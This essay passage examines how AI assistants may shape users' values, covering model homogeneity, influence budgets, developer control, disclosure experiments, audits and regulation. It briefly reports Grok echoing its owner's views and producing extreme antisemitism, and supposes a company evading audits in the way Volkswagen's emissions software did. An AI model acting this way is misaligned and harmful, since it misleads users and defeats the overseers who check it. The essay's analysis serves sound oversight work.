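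Similar wording needn't mean similar values, since two advisers can use the same phrases and disagree about what a daughter owes her father. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring values in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India everyday requests to a chatbot and asked which of several answers they preferred. Some sets of answers ranged from religious and traditional to secular, and others from favouring physical and economic security to favouring personal autonomy. A separate language model then judged where 21 models' own answers fell on the same scales.

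People's preferences varied widely within every country. In English, all 21 models fell almost entirely on the side of secular reasoning and autonomy. Only 41 per cent of people's scores were at or above the lowest model score on both scales, which is how the researchers defined the range the models covered. The models leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some moved towards tradition and security in Hindi.

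The comparison is imperfect because people chose between prepared answers while the models wrote freely, but it suggests that the models share a leaning on matters close to the woman's question. If that leaning carries over to advice about ageing parents, several companies' assistants might all encourage her to put her own independence first, and she would learn little from asking a second one. The benefit to users in the earlier theorem about competing advisers depends on the advisers' biases differing enough to offset each other.

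The most direct evidence comes from *DeliberationBench*, which compared six models and found no significant overall difference in how they changed users' beliefs on any of its 12 discussion topics. There may still have been a difference too small to detect. An effect shared by all the models isn't necessarily bad. The shifts were related to those in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens learn about an issue and discuss it with each other, so the models may partly have been passing on the same good information.

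No study has measured the correlation the table requires, and a similarity score of 0.75 does not imply a correlation of 0.75. To estimate it, researchers could measure how far each model moves people on a hundred contested questions, and whether the models move them in the same direction. On present evidence, several similar models probably count as more than one speaker but fewer speakers than there are models. In Saward's terms ("source or type"), five companies are five sources, but if all five models favour autonomy over duty, one type of claim still dominates.

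### Whether users are becoming more alike

Models can push all their users in the same direction without making them more alike. If everyone moves 1 point towards care homes, average opinion changes but people disagree as much as before. People become more alike if the model pulls them towards a single position. If each person moves a tenth of the way there, the standard deviation of their opinions falls by a tenth. A study that measures only whether differences shrink would miss a uniform shift.

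The evidence of convergence is stronger for writing than for views. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research in which access to generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the work as a whole less diverse. It also cites evidence that recommendation systems make people's choices of what to watch or buy more alike. Neither finding shows that people's moral or political views are converging.

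*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), however, reports that in discussions of 50 controversial topics with a chatbot, 266 participants hardly changed their opinions, while the chatbot's stance moved towards theirs. Personalization increased both shifts. A model that moves towards each user's opinion pushes people in different directions, so it has a smaller common effect than its default opinions would suggest.

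However, a study of this size can't rule out the shift in the example. Suppose people's answers typically change by 15 points between two sittings, for various reasons. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average shift of 1 point, researchers would need about 3,500 people who used the model and as many who didn't. An effect could be too small for most experiments to detect and still move millions of people across the midpoint. But the fact that experiments haven't excluded such an effect isn't evidence that it exists.

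### Limiting how far a system may move someone

Kanwal and Tran accept the constructivist premise that people form their preferences partly through interaction, and conclude that designers should govern an AI system's influence rather than try to eliminate it. One of their proposals, which they call bounded influence, compares a user's preferences under the system with what they would have been under a baseline policy. Let D(t) be the distance between her expected preferences in the two cases at time t. The system must satisfy two conditions:

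D(0) + D(1) + … + D(T) ≤ B

D(t) ≤ δ at every step t

B is the total budget for influence over the whole period, T is now the last step, and δ is the limit at each step. Suppose the woman rates how much weight her own health deserves, from 0 to 100, every day for 100 days. If B is 200 and δ is 5, the assistant could move her rating by 5 points for 40 days or by 2 points for all 100. A lasting change therefore uses more of the budget than a passing one of the same size, which seems right.

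The limit at each step works less well. Kanwal and Tran intend it to control the speed of change, but it caps the gap on a given day, so the assistant could open the full 5 points overnight. Controlling speed would require limiting how much the gap grows from one day to the next. The definition also compares *expected* preferences, so a system that moved her 10 points up or 10 points down with equal probability would leave the expectation unchanged and count as having no influence. Designers could fix both faults without giving up the idea.

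Choosing the baseline is harder. Suppose that after three months with the assistant, the woman gives her own health a weight of 52. The table compares this with the weight she might have given under three baselines.

| Baseline | Her rating under the baseline | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| She gets no advice | 40 | 12 |
| She talks mainly to her brother | 32 | 20 |
| She sees a social worker | 50 | 2 |

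With a limit of 5, the assistant passes only if the social worker is the baseline. Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave the choice of baseline open. They suggest minimal intervention for some settings and a human tutor for education, and concede that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. If the woman neglects her health because her family has always expected daughters to, then under the brother's baseline that expectation would count as neutral and any challenge to it as interference.

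A constructivist should have expected this, since every baseline favours whoever would otherwise have shaped the user's views. A developer might prefer its assistant's previous version as the baseline because the two are easy to compare, but ten updates could then move users by 10 points in total, 1 point each, without any update exceeding a limit of 5. As more people use AI systems, it will also get harder to find anyone whose views show what users would have thought without AI.

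Even with an agreed baseline, a limit on how far each user's opinion can shift does not prevent a common shift. Suppose a billion users each move by 1 point, well within a limit of 5. Average opinion moves by about 0.00003 points if their directions are random, but by 1 point if they all move the same way. The limit allows both outcomes because it applies to each user separately. Separate limits for each developer wouldn't help if the developers' models pushed in the same direction.

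A regulator could add a much lower limit on the average shift across all users. It would still need the individual limit, because a system could keep the average steady by pushing religious users one way and secular users the other. But the combined rule would block widespread changes that most people would welcome, such as fewer parents thinking it acceptable to hit their children. Somebody would have to decide which changes to exempt, and that again raises the question of who has the authority to do so.

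Kanwal and Tran say that the problem becomes harder when many users influence one another, and that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. The second point justifies tighter limits for a model with a billion users than for one with a thousand. Someone would then get more guarded advice because her assistant is popular. Such uneven rules have a precedent in Britain, which requires political impartiality from broadcasters but not from newspapers. A sensible regulator would probably treat a limit on the average as a warning that triggers an inquiry rather than as a strict prohibition.

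### Reticence and variety as repairs

The simplest way to reduce a common push is for the assistant to keep its opinions on contested values to itself, as some developers already ask in their published rules. It would give the woman the facts about her father's condition, describe the considerations on each side and leave the judgement to her. If this reduced a typical bias from 1 point to 0.2, one model would move average opinion no more than 25 independent speakers would if each had a typical bias of 1 point.

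A reticent model can still influence people. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, 31 per cent of people who talked with a balanced chatbot changed their opinion, almost the same share as among people whose chatbot reinforced their views (33 per cent). The groups were small, and people may have moved in different directions, in which case much of the effect would cancel out.

*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* suggests that the opinions of people who talk to the same model may move in the same direction. In its simulated discussions, a model instructed to be neutral pulled groups from extreme opinions towards balanced ones. The participants were also language models, so real groups may behave differently. But the result is plausible, because a balanced answer implies that both positions are reasonable. Someone who believes that caring for a parent is an absolute duty has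 good reason to see such an answer as disagreement.

Someone also has to decide which questions are contested. Few people would want an assistant to be reticent about whether slavery was wrong, and a woman who asks whether her husband's violence is her fault needs a clear answer. Reticence makes most sense where people who know the facts still disagree because they weigh them differently. But it disappoints users who want a verdict, and a developer that adopts it may lose them to a competitor that doesn't.

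Variety between models would preserve more candid advice, but competition may not produce that variety. Davey and colleagues found that the better a model handled a language, the less varied its answers in that language were compared with people's. If that pattern holds more generally, companies that compete on quality may end up with similar models. Churches, trade unions or national broadcasters could commission models with openly different outlooks, but these would add little variety unless many people used them.

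A developer could imitate independent speakers by randomly assigning each user one of 500 versions of a model with different leanings. The average shift in users' values would almost disappear, but each user would be worse off because her moral advice would come from a version chosen at random without her knowledge. People already get a somewhat random selection of advisers through their families and neighbours, but they know who those advisers are and can often guess their biases. Reducing the average shift therefore doesn't make the influence on any particular user legitimate.

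It may be better to have one model give several differing responses at once. Zhang and colleagues asked single models to write four responses together "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with at least one that favoured security rose from 30 to 53 per cent. Responses written this way by one model were also much better data for teaching models people's differing preferences than ordinary responses from 21 models. Writing the responses together helps because the model can avoid repeating itself, much as an opposition party looks for what the government has left out.

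Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording requests for metaphors also made the answers more varied, and they note that companies can build such instructions into their products. The most common idea became less dominant, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase, so some of the extra variety may have been in style. A developer could similarly respond to a question about values with four answers that sound different but all put the daughter's independence first.

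Naming the outlook behind each answer would make this easier to detect. If the woman asked what she owed her father, the assistant could explain how a Catholic priest might answer and how a carers' charity might. She could then ask a priest whether the first answer was fair. The developer would still choose which outlooks to include, so people whose outlook was missing would need a way to get it added.

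## The developer behind the model

When an assistant explains how a priest and a carers' charity would each answer the woman's question about her father, its developer has decided that she should hear those two views, and could remove the priest's at any time. A defender of AI systems might reply that politicians have people behind them too. Parties pick candidates, donors pay for campaigns, and speechwriters write words that voters think are the senator's own. If voters can legitimately accept a senator who delivers other people's words, perhaps users can accept a model whose developer shapes its answers.

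The comparison partly holds, since few politicians speak only for themselves. But a speechwriter can't make a senator give the speech. A senator's party can't cast her vote either, though it can threaten to back a primary rival, and most senators do what their party wants most of the time. In 2017 John McCain voted against his party's bill to undo parts of Barack Obama's health care law, and the bill failed. The party's leaders couldn't take away his seat, because Arizona's voters had elected him.

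Unlike an elected representative, a model holds no office that would let it defy its developer. In June 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and more deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer a "major fail" and said he was working on it. A party leader who dislikes what a senator says has to argue with her or wait for an election, but a developer who dislikes what a model says can change the model. Developers do train some models to refuse certain requests, but they choose which requests and can remove the refusals with further training.

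The developer can also change the model in every conversation at once without announcing it, which matters because Saward requires acceptance to be intentional and ongoing. Suppose the woman has compared an assistant's advice with her own experience for a year and has come to trust it. If the developer then changes how the assistant weighs duty against independence without telling her, she will go on trusting it even though she hasn't tested its new behavior. She can object to the model, but it can't change its own rules, and the people who can aren't in the conversation.

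Users can't even be sure from a product's name which company's model they are using. According to *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026), xAI's Grok Bot will use other companies' models, including one of Anthropic's. Someone who thinks she knows Grok's outlook may therefore be reading an answer from a competitor's model.

### How developers change what models say

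The earliest opportunity is the text a model learns from. In June 2025 Musk said that xAI would have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain it on the result. Outsiders can't tell how far the company went. Anthropic's practice is better documented. Its constitution sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses this document to rank responses and to produce synthetic training data, which is text that a model writes for models to learn from.

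Ranking happens during feedback training. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*, Anthropic uses training to reward answers it calls neutral, including statements about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". The Decoder sees this as a concession to current political demands in the United States, but that is a guess about motive. A kinder explanation is that a push towards tradition may have brought Claude closer to the public, since Zhang and colleagues found that 21 models leaned much further towards secular reasoning and personal autonomy than the public did. Whatever the motive, Anthropic chose which way to move the model and how far.

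Written rules let a developer change many answers with one edit. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, and says that other guidance and training should be consistent with it. Azar notes that the January 2026 version moved from rigid rules to reasoning from principles. That probably improves answers in unusual cases, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the model complies. Anyone can see whether a model has broken a rule against recommending a candidate, but fair-minded readers may disagree about whether it has respected a user's judgement.

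A faster method is to add instructions that the model receives with each conversation and users normally don't see. The developer can change these in minutes without retraining the model. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people had asked about other things. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions and started to publish them. In July, xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) recounts that within days Grok was producing extreme antisemitism and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line and later blamed an update that contained further instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering.

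In the same month, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that Grok sometimes looked up Musk's own posts before answering questions about controversial subjects. The published instructions did not tell it to do this. xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, had reasoned that it should find out what the company or Musk thought. This is the more troubling episode for the analogy with politicians. A senator who checks with her donor before speaking knows she is doing it for him, and a journalist might find their emails. Here the owner's views reached the public without anyone ordering it, so a search for an order would have found nothing.

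Advertisers give developers another reason to alter what models say. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT. It keeps the adverts separate from the answers and says they do not influence the answers. Governments are the remaining source of pressure. The memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells US federal agencies to write two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into their contracts for language models. It carries out an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", a title that strongly suggests the government had left-wing bias in mind. By May 2026 the Department of Energy was applying the requirements to its own purchases (*Unbiased AI Principles*, 2026). The memorandum binds only agencies and their suppliers. But if a company finds it cheaper to sell one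 model to everybody, terms that a government negotiates for its own staff may affect the advice that the woman receives.

### Whether a model's politics follow its maker's

Developers' control over their models might lead each model to share its owner's politics, and a study of nearly 500 US races in the 2026 elections seems to support this. The company Convovo ran the study with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that Grok recommended the Republican in 92 per cent of tests, while OpenAI's GPT chose the Democrat in 97 per cent. The study tested the models through the interface that programmers use and required them to pick a candidate. Most people use an app, which may behave differently, and few insist that it name a candidate.

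The details also suggest that ownership alone doesn't explain Grok's slant. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), Grok relied notably on conservative sources, and it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no access to the web. Much of the slant therefore probably came from the search results. xAI still decides how Grok searches and how far it trusts what it finds, but that is a different kind of control from training a model to prefer Republicans. The researchers also found signs that some requests to Grok contained extra instructions they couldn't see. These may have had nothing to do with politics, but outsiders have no way to find out.

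Evidence from Japan further weakens the link. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI the profiles of invented voters before an 11-party election and collected 36,300 observations. Stanford FSI, a university research institute, reports that letting a model search posts on X, Musk's social network, made its recommendations more left-leaning. Some models also treated the website of the Communist Party's newspaper as ordinary news media. Musk presumably did not intend to help Japanese communists. The same design choice apparently had different political effects in two countries because the available material differed.

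A developer therefore has more control over a model than over its effect on users. It can change the model whenever it likes, but it may not know which way the change will push people. This weakens the charge that models are their owners' mouthpieces, but it does little to defend value shaping, because a developer that didn't intend a slant has given users no reasons for it and may be unable to say when it began.

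### What users gain from being told

A natural remedy is to tell users who is behind the influence and what that party wants. Three sets of experiments in 2026 tested such notices, and their results seem to conflict.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. It had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to conceal that aim. One group saw no notice, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would take and the order to hide its purpose.

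In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had a chatbot argue with Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. They warned one group of 132 people that the AI would try to change their minds. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book with the help of a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, and they instructed some of the chatbots to push those books. They gave one group of readers a warning and "Sponsored" labels.

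| What people learned | What the researchers measured | Without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | Shift in support for a policy (0–100) | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| The speaker is an AI, and these are its aim and instructions | Shift in support for a policy (0–100) | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| The AI will try to change your mind | Fall in belief in a conspiracy theory (0–100) | 10.9 | 9.1 |
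| The chatbot promotes some books, which carry labels | Share of people choosing a sponsored book | 61.2% | 55.5% |

Only the second notice made a statistically significant difference. The first, a label, failed because it gave people information they already had. Between 98 and 99 per cent of people in every group knew they had talked with an AI, and nearly 30 per cent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

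The warning in the conspiracy experiment is unlikely to have cut the chatbot's persuasive effect in half, as the notice in the policy experiment did. Costello and colleagues calculated at least a 97 per cent probability that the warned group kept half the effect or more. The sample was too small to reliably detect a loss of less than about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the effect, so the warning may still have weakened the chatbot a little.

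The content of the notices may be part of the explanation. People in the conspiracy experiment learned only that the AI would try to persuade them. Those in the policy experiment learned that a campaign had told it to argue one side and to keep quiet about doing so, which would make most people suspicious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the aim, the method and the concealment together, so nobody knows which of them produced the effect.

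The subject probably matters as well. In the conspiracy experiment, the chatbot's effect depended on evidence. A version told to inform rather than persuade reduced belief by 11.6 points, while one that had to persuade without evidence or reasoning reduced it by only 3.8. If someone thinks the moon landings were faked, a good explanation of the shadows in the photographs is just as good when it comes from a person with an agenda. But a policy argument can mislead by leaving facts out, even if everything in it is true, so learning that the speaker wants to win is a reason to discount it. This is a conjecture, because no experiment has tested both notices on both subjects.

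In the shopping experiment, the warning gave people little reason to resist. Salvi and colleagues had chosen the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and a reader who took one lost little. The study was also large enough to be informative. Its margins of error allow for a drop of up to 12 percentage points in the share of people choosing sponsored books. Halving the chatbot's influence would have taken a drop of about 20 points, because people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book a fifth of the time. After the researchers revealed everything, the share of people who preferred their book to a dollar in cash fell by about 5 points in each of the persuasion groups, including the one that had seen the labels from the start.

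So a notice seems to work when it tells people something new that changes how much weight the speaker's arguments deserve. That is encouraging for rules on political campaigns, which have an aim and instructions that a notice can quote. It is less encouraging for an assistant that leans towards independence because of something in its training, since the developer may have written no such instruction, just as xAI hadn't told Grok to consult Musk. The developer could still measure the leaning and disclose it, for example by telling the woman that the assistant usually gives a carer's health more weight than most people do. Nobody has tested a notice like that, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even theirs may become less effective once people have seen it often enough.

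Developers also have a reason not to disclose voluntarily. People who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. An honest persuader would put itself at a disadvantage to competitors that said nothing, which is a fairly strong argument for making such notices compulsory.

### Rules that anyone can read

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules that bear on value shaping. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda and to be objective by default, according to OpenAI's summary. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through hidden instructions in ChatGPT. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to manipulate people and, by default, to keep its opinions on divisive political questions to itself.

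Users can cite these promises, but they cover less than they first appear to. OpenAI's promise about hidden instructions covers its own products, and the company says users and businesses building on its models can override most of the Model Spec. A care-home chain could presumably build an assistant on the same model and give it a more commercial outlook, within whatever limits OpenAI enforces. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its main general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

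The legal scholar Yuval Shany points to other gaps in an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. He asks what sources Anthropic's more detailed guidelines draw on, which of those sources prevail when they conflict, and how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers investigating the company or users comparing it with a competitor. He still considers publication a step in the right direction. Lawfare, a website on law and security, finds it unclear what the constitution means for the average user. Unlike a national constitution, which gives citizens rights they can take to court, a developer's constitution gives users a description of what the developer intends.

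Publishing a rule also doesn't show when it changed or what else changed with it, but a change log would help. After xAI began publishing Grok's instructions, outsiders could read the "politically incorrect" line and see when it was added and removed. Without that record, they could only have guessed why Grok's answers changed. But the log covered only instructions, so it couldn't have explained why Grok searched for Musk's posts. More than a year later, Convovo noticed unseen instructions, which suggests that published instructions may not be complete either.

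A more useful log would record changes in behaviour, whatever their cause. With each new version, a developer could publish the old and new answers to a few thousand questions about contested values, and mark those where the balance between views had shifted. The woman wouldn't read it, but a journalist or a carers' charity might, and they could tell her that the assistant had started to treat care homes more favourably in March. Someone other than the developer would have to choose the questions, because the developer could pick ones on which nothing had changed.

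### Auditors outside the company

Outside groups already test models without the developers' help, and they do this best where a question has a right answer. Before the 2026 elections, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, checked what models said about how to vote. Its *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) rates 89 per cent of GPT-5.5's responses as accurate, specific and complete, compared with 61 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong date for election day.

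Neutrality is harder to test because auditors first have to define it. The Decoder reports that in a test Anthropic designed, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95. Vetto, a company that evaluates models, tested newer models on 54 scenarios, each a conversation of 26 to 30 messages. Grok 4.3 had the highest pass rate, at 72 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest, at 30.

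The models may have changed between the two tests, but the tests also measured different things. Vetto used adversarial conversations to check, among other things, whether a model gave in as the user pressed it towards a political side. A model could resist that pressure and still pick Republicans in nine races out of ten when asked to choose. Vetto also warns that both human and AI judges may let their own politics affect their verdicts. Several auditors with different definitions are therefore better than one official score, which a developer could train its model to meet.

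Outside tests also miss narrow changes. Suppose a developer alters the answers to one question in a thousand. An auditor who asks n questions at random has a probability of 1 − 0.999ⁿ of getting at least one altered answer, which is 63 per cent for 1,000 questions and about 95 per cent for 3,000. Even then she may see nothing wrong, because the altered answer will look as sensible as the one it replaced. She would need the previous version for comparison, and developers often withdraw old models.

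A developer might also treat auditors differently from customers. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. An AI company could do something similar far more easily if auditors all used the API while the public used an app. Auditors can reduce that risk by collecting answers from ordinary accounts, including ones that volunteers have used for months.

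### Keeping adverts away from advice

The shopping experiment suggests that the danger in chatbot advertising lies mostly in what the model writes, so regulating that would be a better remedy than labels, which only change how adverts look. When the chatbot put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent of people chose one, not significantly more than the 22.4 per cent who did so with the search engine. The share rose above 60 per cent only when the chatbot argued for the books. When it was also told to hide its intentions, the share fell to 40.7 per cent, but people found it much harder to tell which books it was promoting.

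A developer could have one system write the answer with no information about who has paid, and another place adverts beside it afterwards. Newspapers have long separated reporters from advertising staff to keep advertisers from influencing coverage. OpenAI's commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue goes further, since it also covers how the company trains its models. Separating the two systems would not stop a company from training a model on whatever pleased advertisers most over a year.

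This matters more for values than for books. A care-home chain gains a little if the assistant names one of its homes. It gains much more if the assistant leads the woman to see herself as exhausted and entitled to a rest, because then she'll want a care home before she sees an advert for one. That conversation doesn't mention a product, so there is nothing to label as advertising.

Auditors could look for this with the method Salvi and colleagues used, which was to assign sponsors to books at random, so that any difference in how often people chose the sponsored books had to come from the promotion. A regulator could require a company to switch a sponsor's adverts on in some randomly chosen towns and off in others, then compare what its assistant said to carers in each. If the assistant dwelt more on exhaustion where the care-home chain was advertising, the sponsor's influence would be getting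 past the firewall. The test would miss a trained leaning that was the same in every town, so the auditor would still need to know how the company trained the model.

### Governments with power over developers

Regulators can demand information that outside auditors can't. Under the US memorandum, agencies have to ask suppliers for documents about a model and for a way to report biased outputs. They may also ask for the model's hidden instructions, the results of the company's own bias tests, and any changes it made to satisfy a foreign government. A supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. Agencies should avoid demanding the most sensitive technical data, such as the numbers that make up the model. The memorandum lapses after two years unless the government extends it.

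Its neutrality principle forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output, with a sensible exception for judgements that the user asks for or can readily find out about. Similarly, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which protects US consumers from deceptive business practices, proposed treating the distortion of a model's outputs for undisclosed ideological aims as possible deception. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that a company may avoid the charge by making truthful statements about its model's aims. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the standard would be what users request or reasonably expect.

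A constructivist could support that much, since it allows both a Catholic assistant and a secular one, provided each says what it is. The policy experiment also suggests that people use information about a speaker's aims. But someone has to decide whether a company has complied. The EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, told the commission that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the commission the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. It added that such vague terms would let officials put improper informal pressure on developers. The New Republic points out that the statement mentions xAI only once, in a footnote about advertising, while its example of a company that might be tempted to distort outputs rests on a news story about someone at Anthropic. Uneven examples don't prove that enforcement would be uneven, but they could lead a developer to expect it.

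Elected governments have the authorization that developers lack, so a defender of the rules could argue that the rules put voters in charge of the models. But the models also influence voters, which weakens this argument. A government that decides what counts as neutral helps shape the opinions on which the public will judge it at the next election. Thompson's argument that sitting politicians shouldn't draw their own districts applies at least as strongly here. Requiring companies to disclose their models' aims gives officials much less of this power than letting officials decide which outputs are true.

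The same concern arises when national rules replace local ones. In its proposal, the FTC argues that federal law can override state laws that require companies to alter truthful outputs, and it names Colorado's law as one of them. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that the executive order behind the proposal also calls for a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models, which would displace conflicting state laws. A single national standard would be easier to follow than fifty state ones, but it would also leave companies with only one set of officials to please.

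The European Union has stronger formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, the same notice that made no difference in the policy experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the EU's law on political advertising is a better template, because it requires advertisers to name the sponsor and, where they use personal data, to explain how they chose whom to target. That law doesn't cover chatbots. Since August, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act doesn't require neutrality on contested values, and it probably shouldn't. But the Commission may be able to use its evaluations to check whether a company has told the truth about its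 model.

### Who could verify a model's rules

With enough questions and accounts, outsiders can check whether a model's answers fit its published rules. But they can't tell from the answers alone whether the company has done anything to the model that the rules forbid. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its commitments go beyond directly measurable behaviour and concern its intentions in training. If ChatGPT kept a lonely user talking for another hour, nobody could tell from the transcript whether OpenAI had trained it to do so for money or whether she was enjoying the conversation.

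The company's staff could know, and some of them might speak up, which is one reason to protect whistleblowers. But the developer can't verify everything itself. Anthropic says Claude's behaviour may not always reflect its constitution, and commits to reporting where the two differ. This is honest, but it leaves the company to decide which differences are worth reporting.

An outside inspector would need the training records, the complete instructions in use on a given day, and earlier versions of the model to run beside the current one. Companies have fair reasons to keep some of this from competitors, but they already show comparable secrets to tax inspectors and financial auditors, who must keep them confidential. Keeping the inspector independent is harder. An inspector paid by the developer would want to keep its client, and one appointed by a minister might scrutinize the minister's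 critics most closely. It would be safer to give several inspectors, each paid by a different body, the same access and let each publish its findings without the company's or the government's approval.

If an inspector reported that the woman's assistant had followed its rules all year, she would know that nobody had secretly altered it to sell her a care home. She would still have to decide whether she liked the rules, and the inspector could do nothing about them if she didn't.
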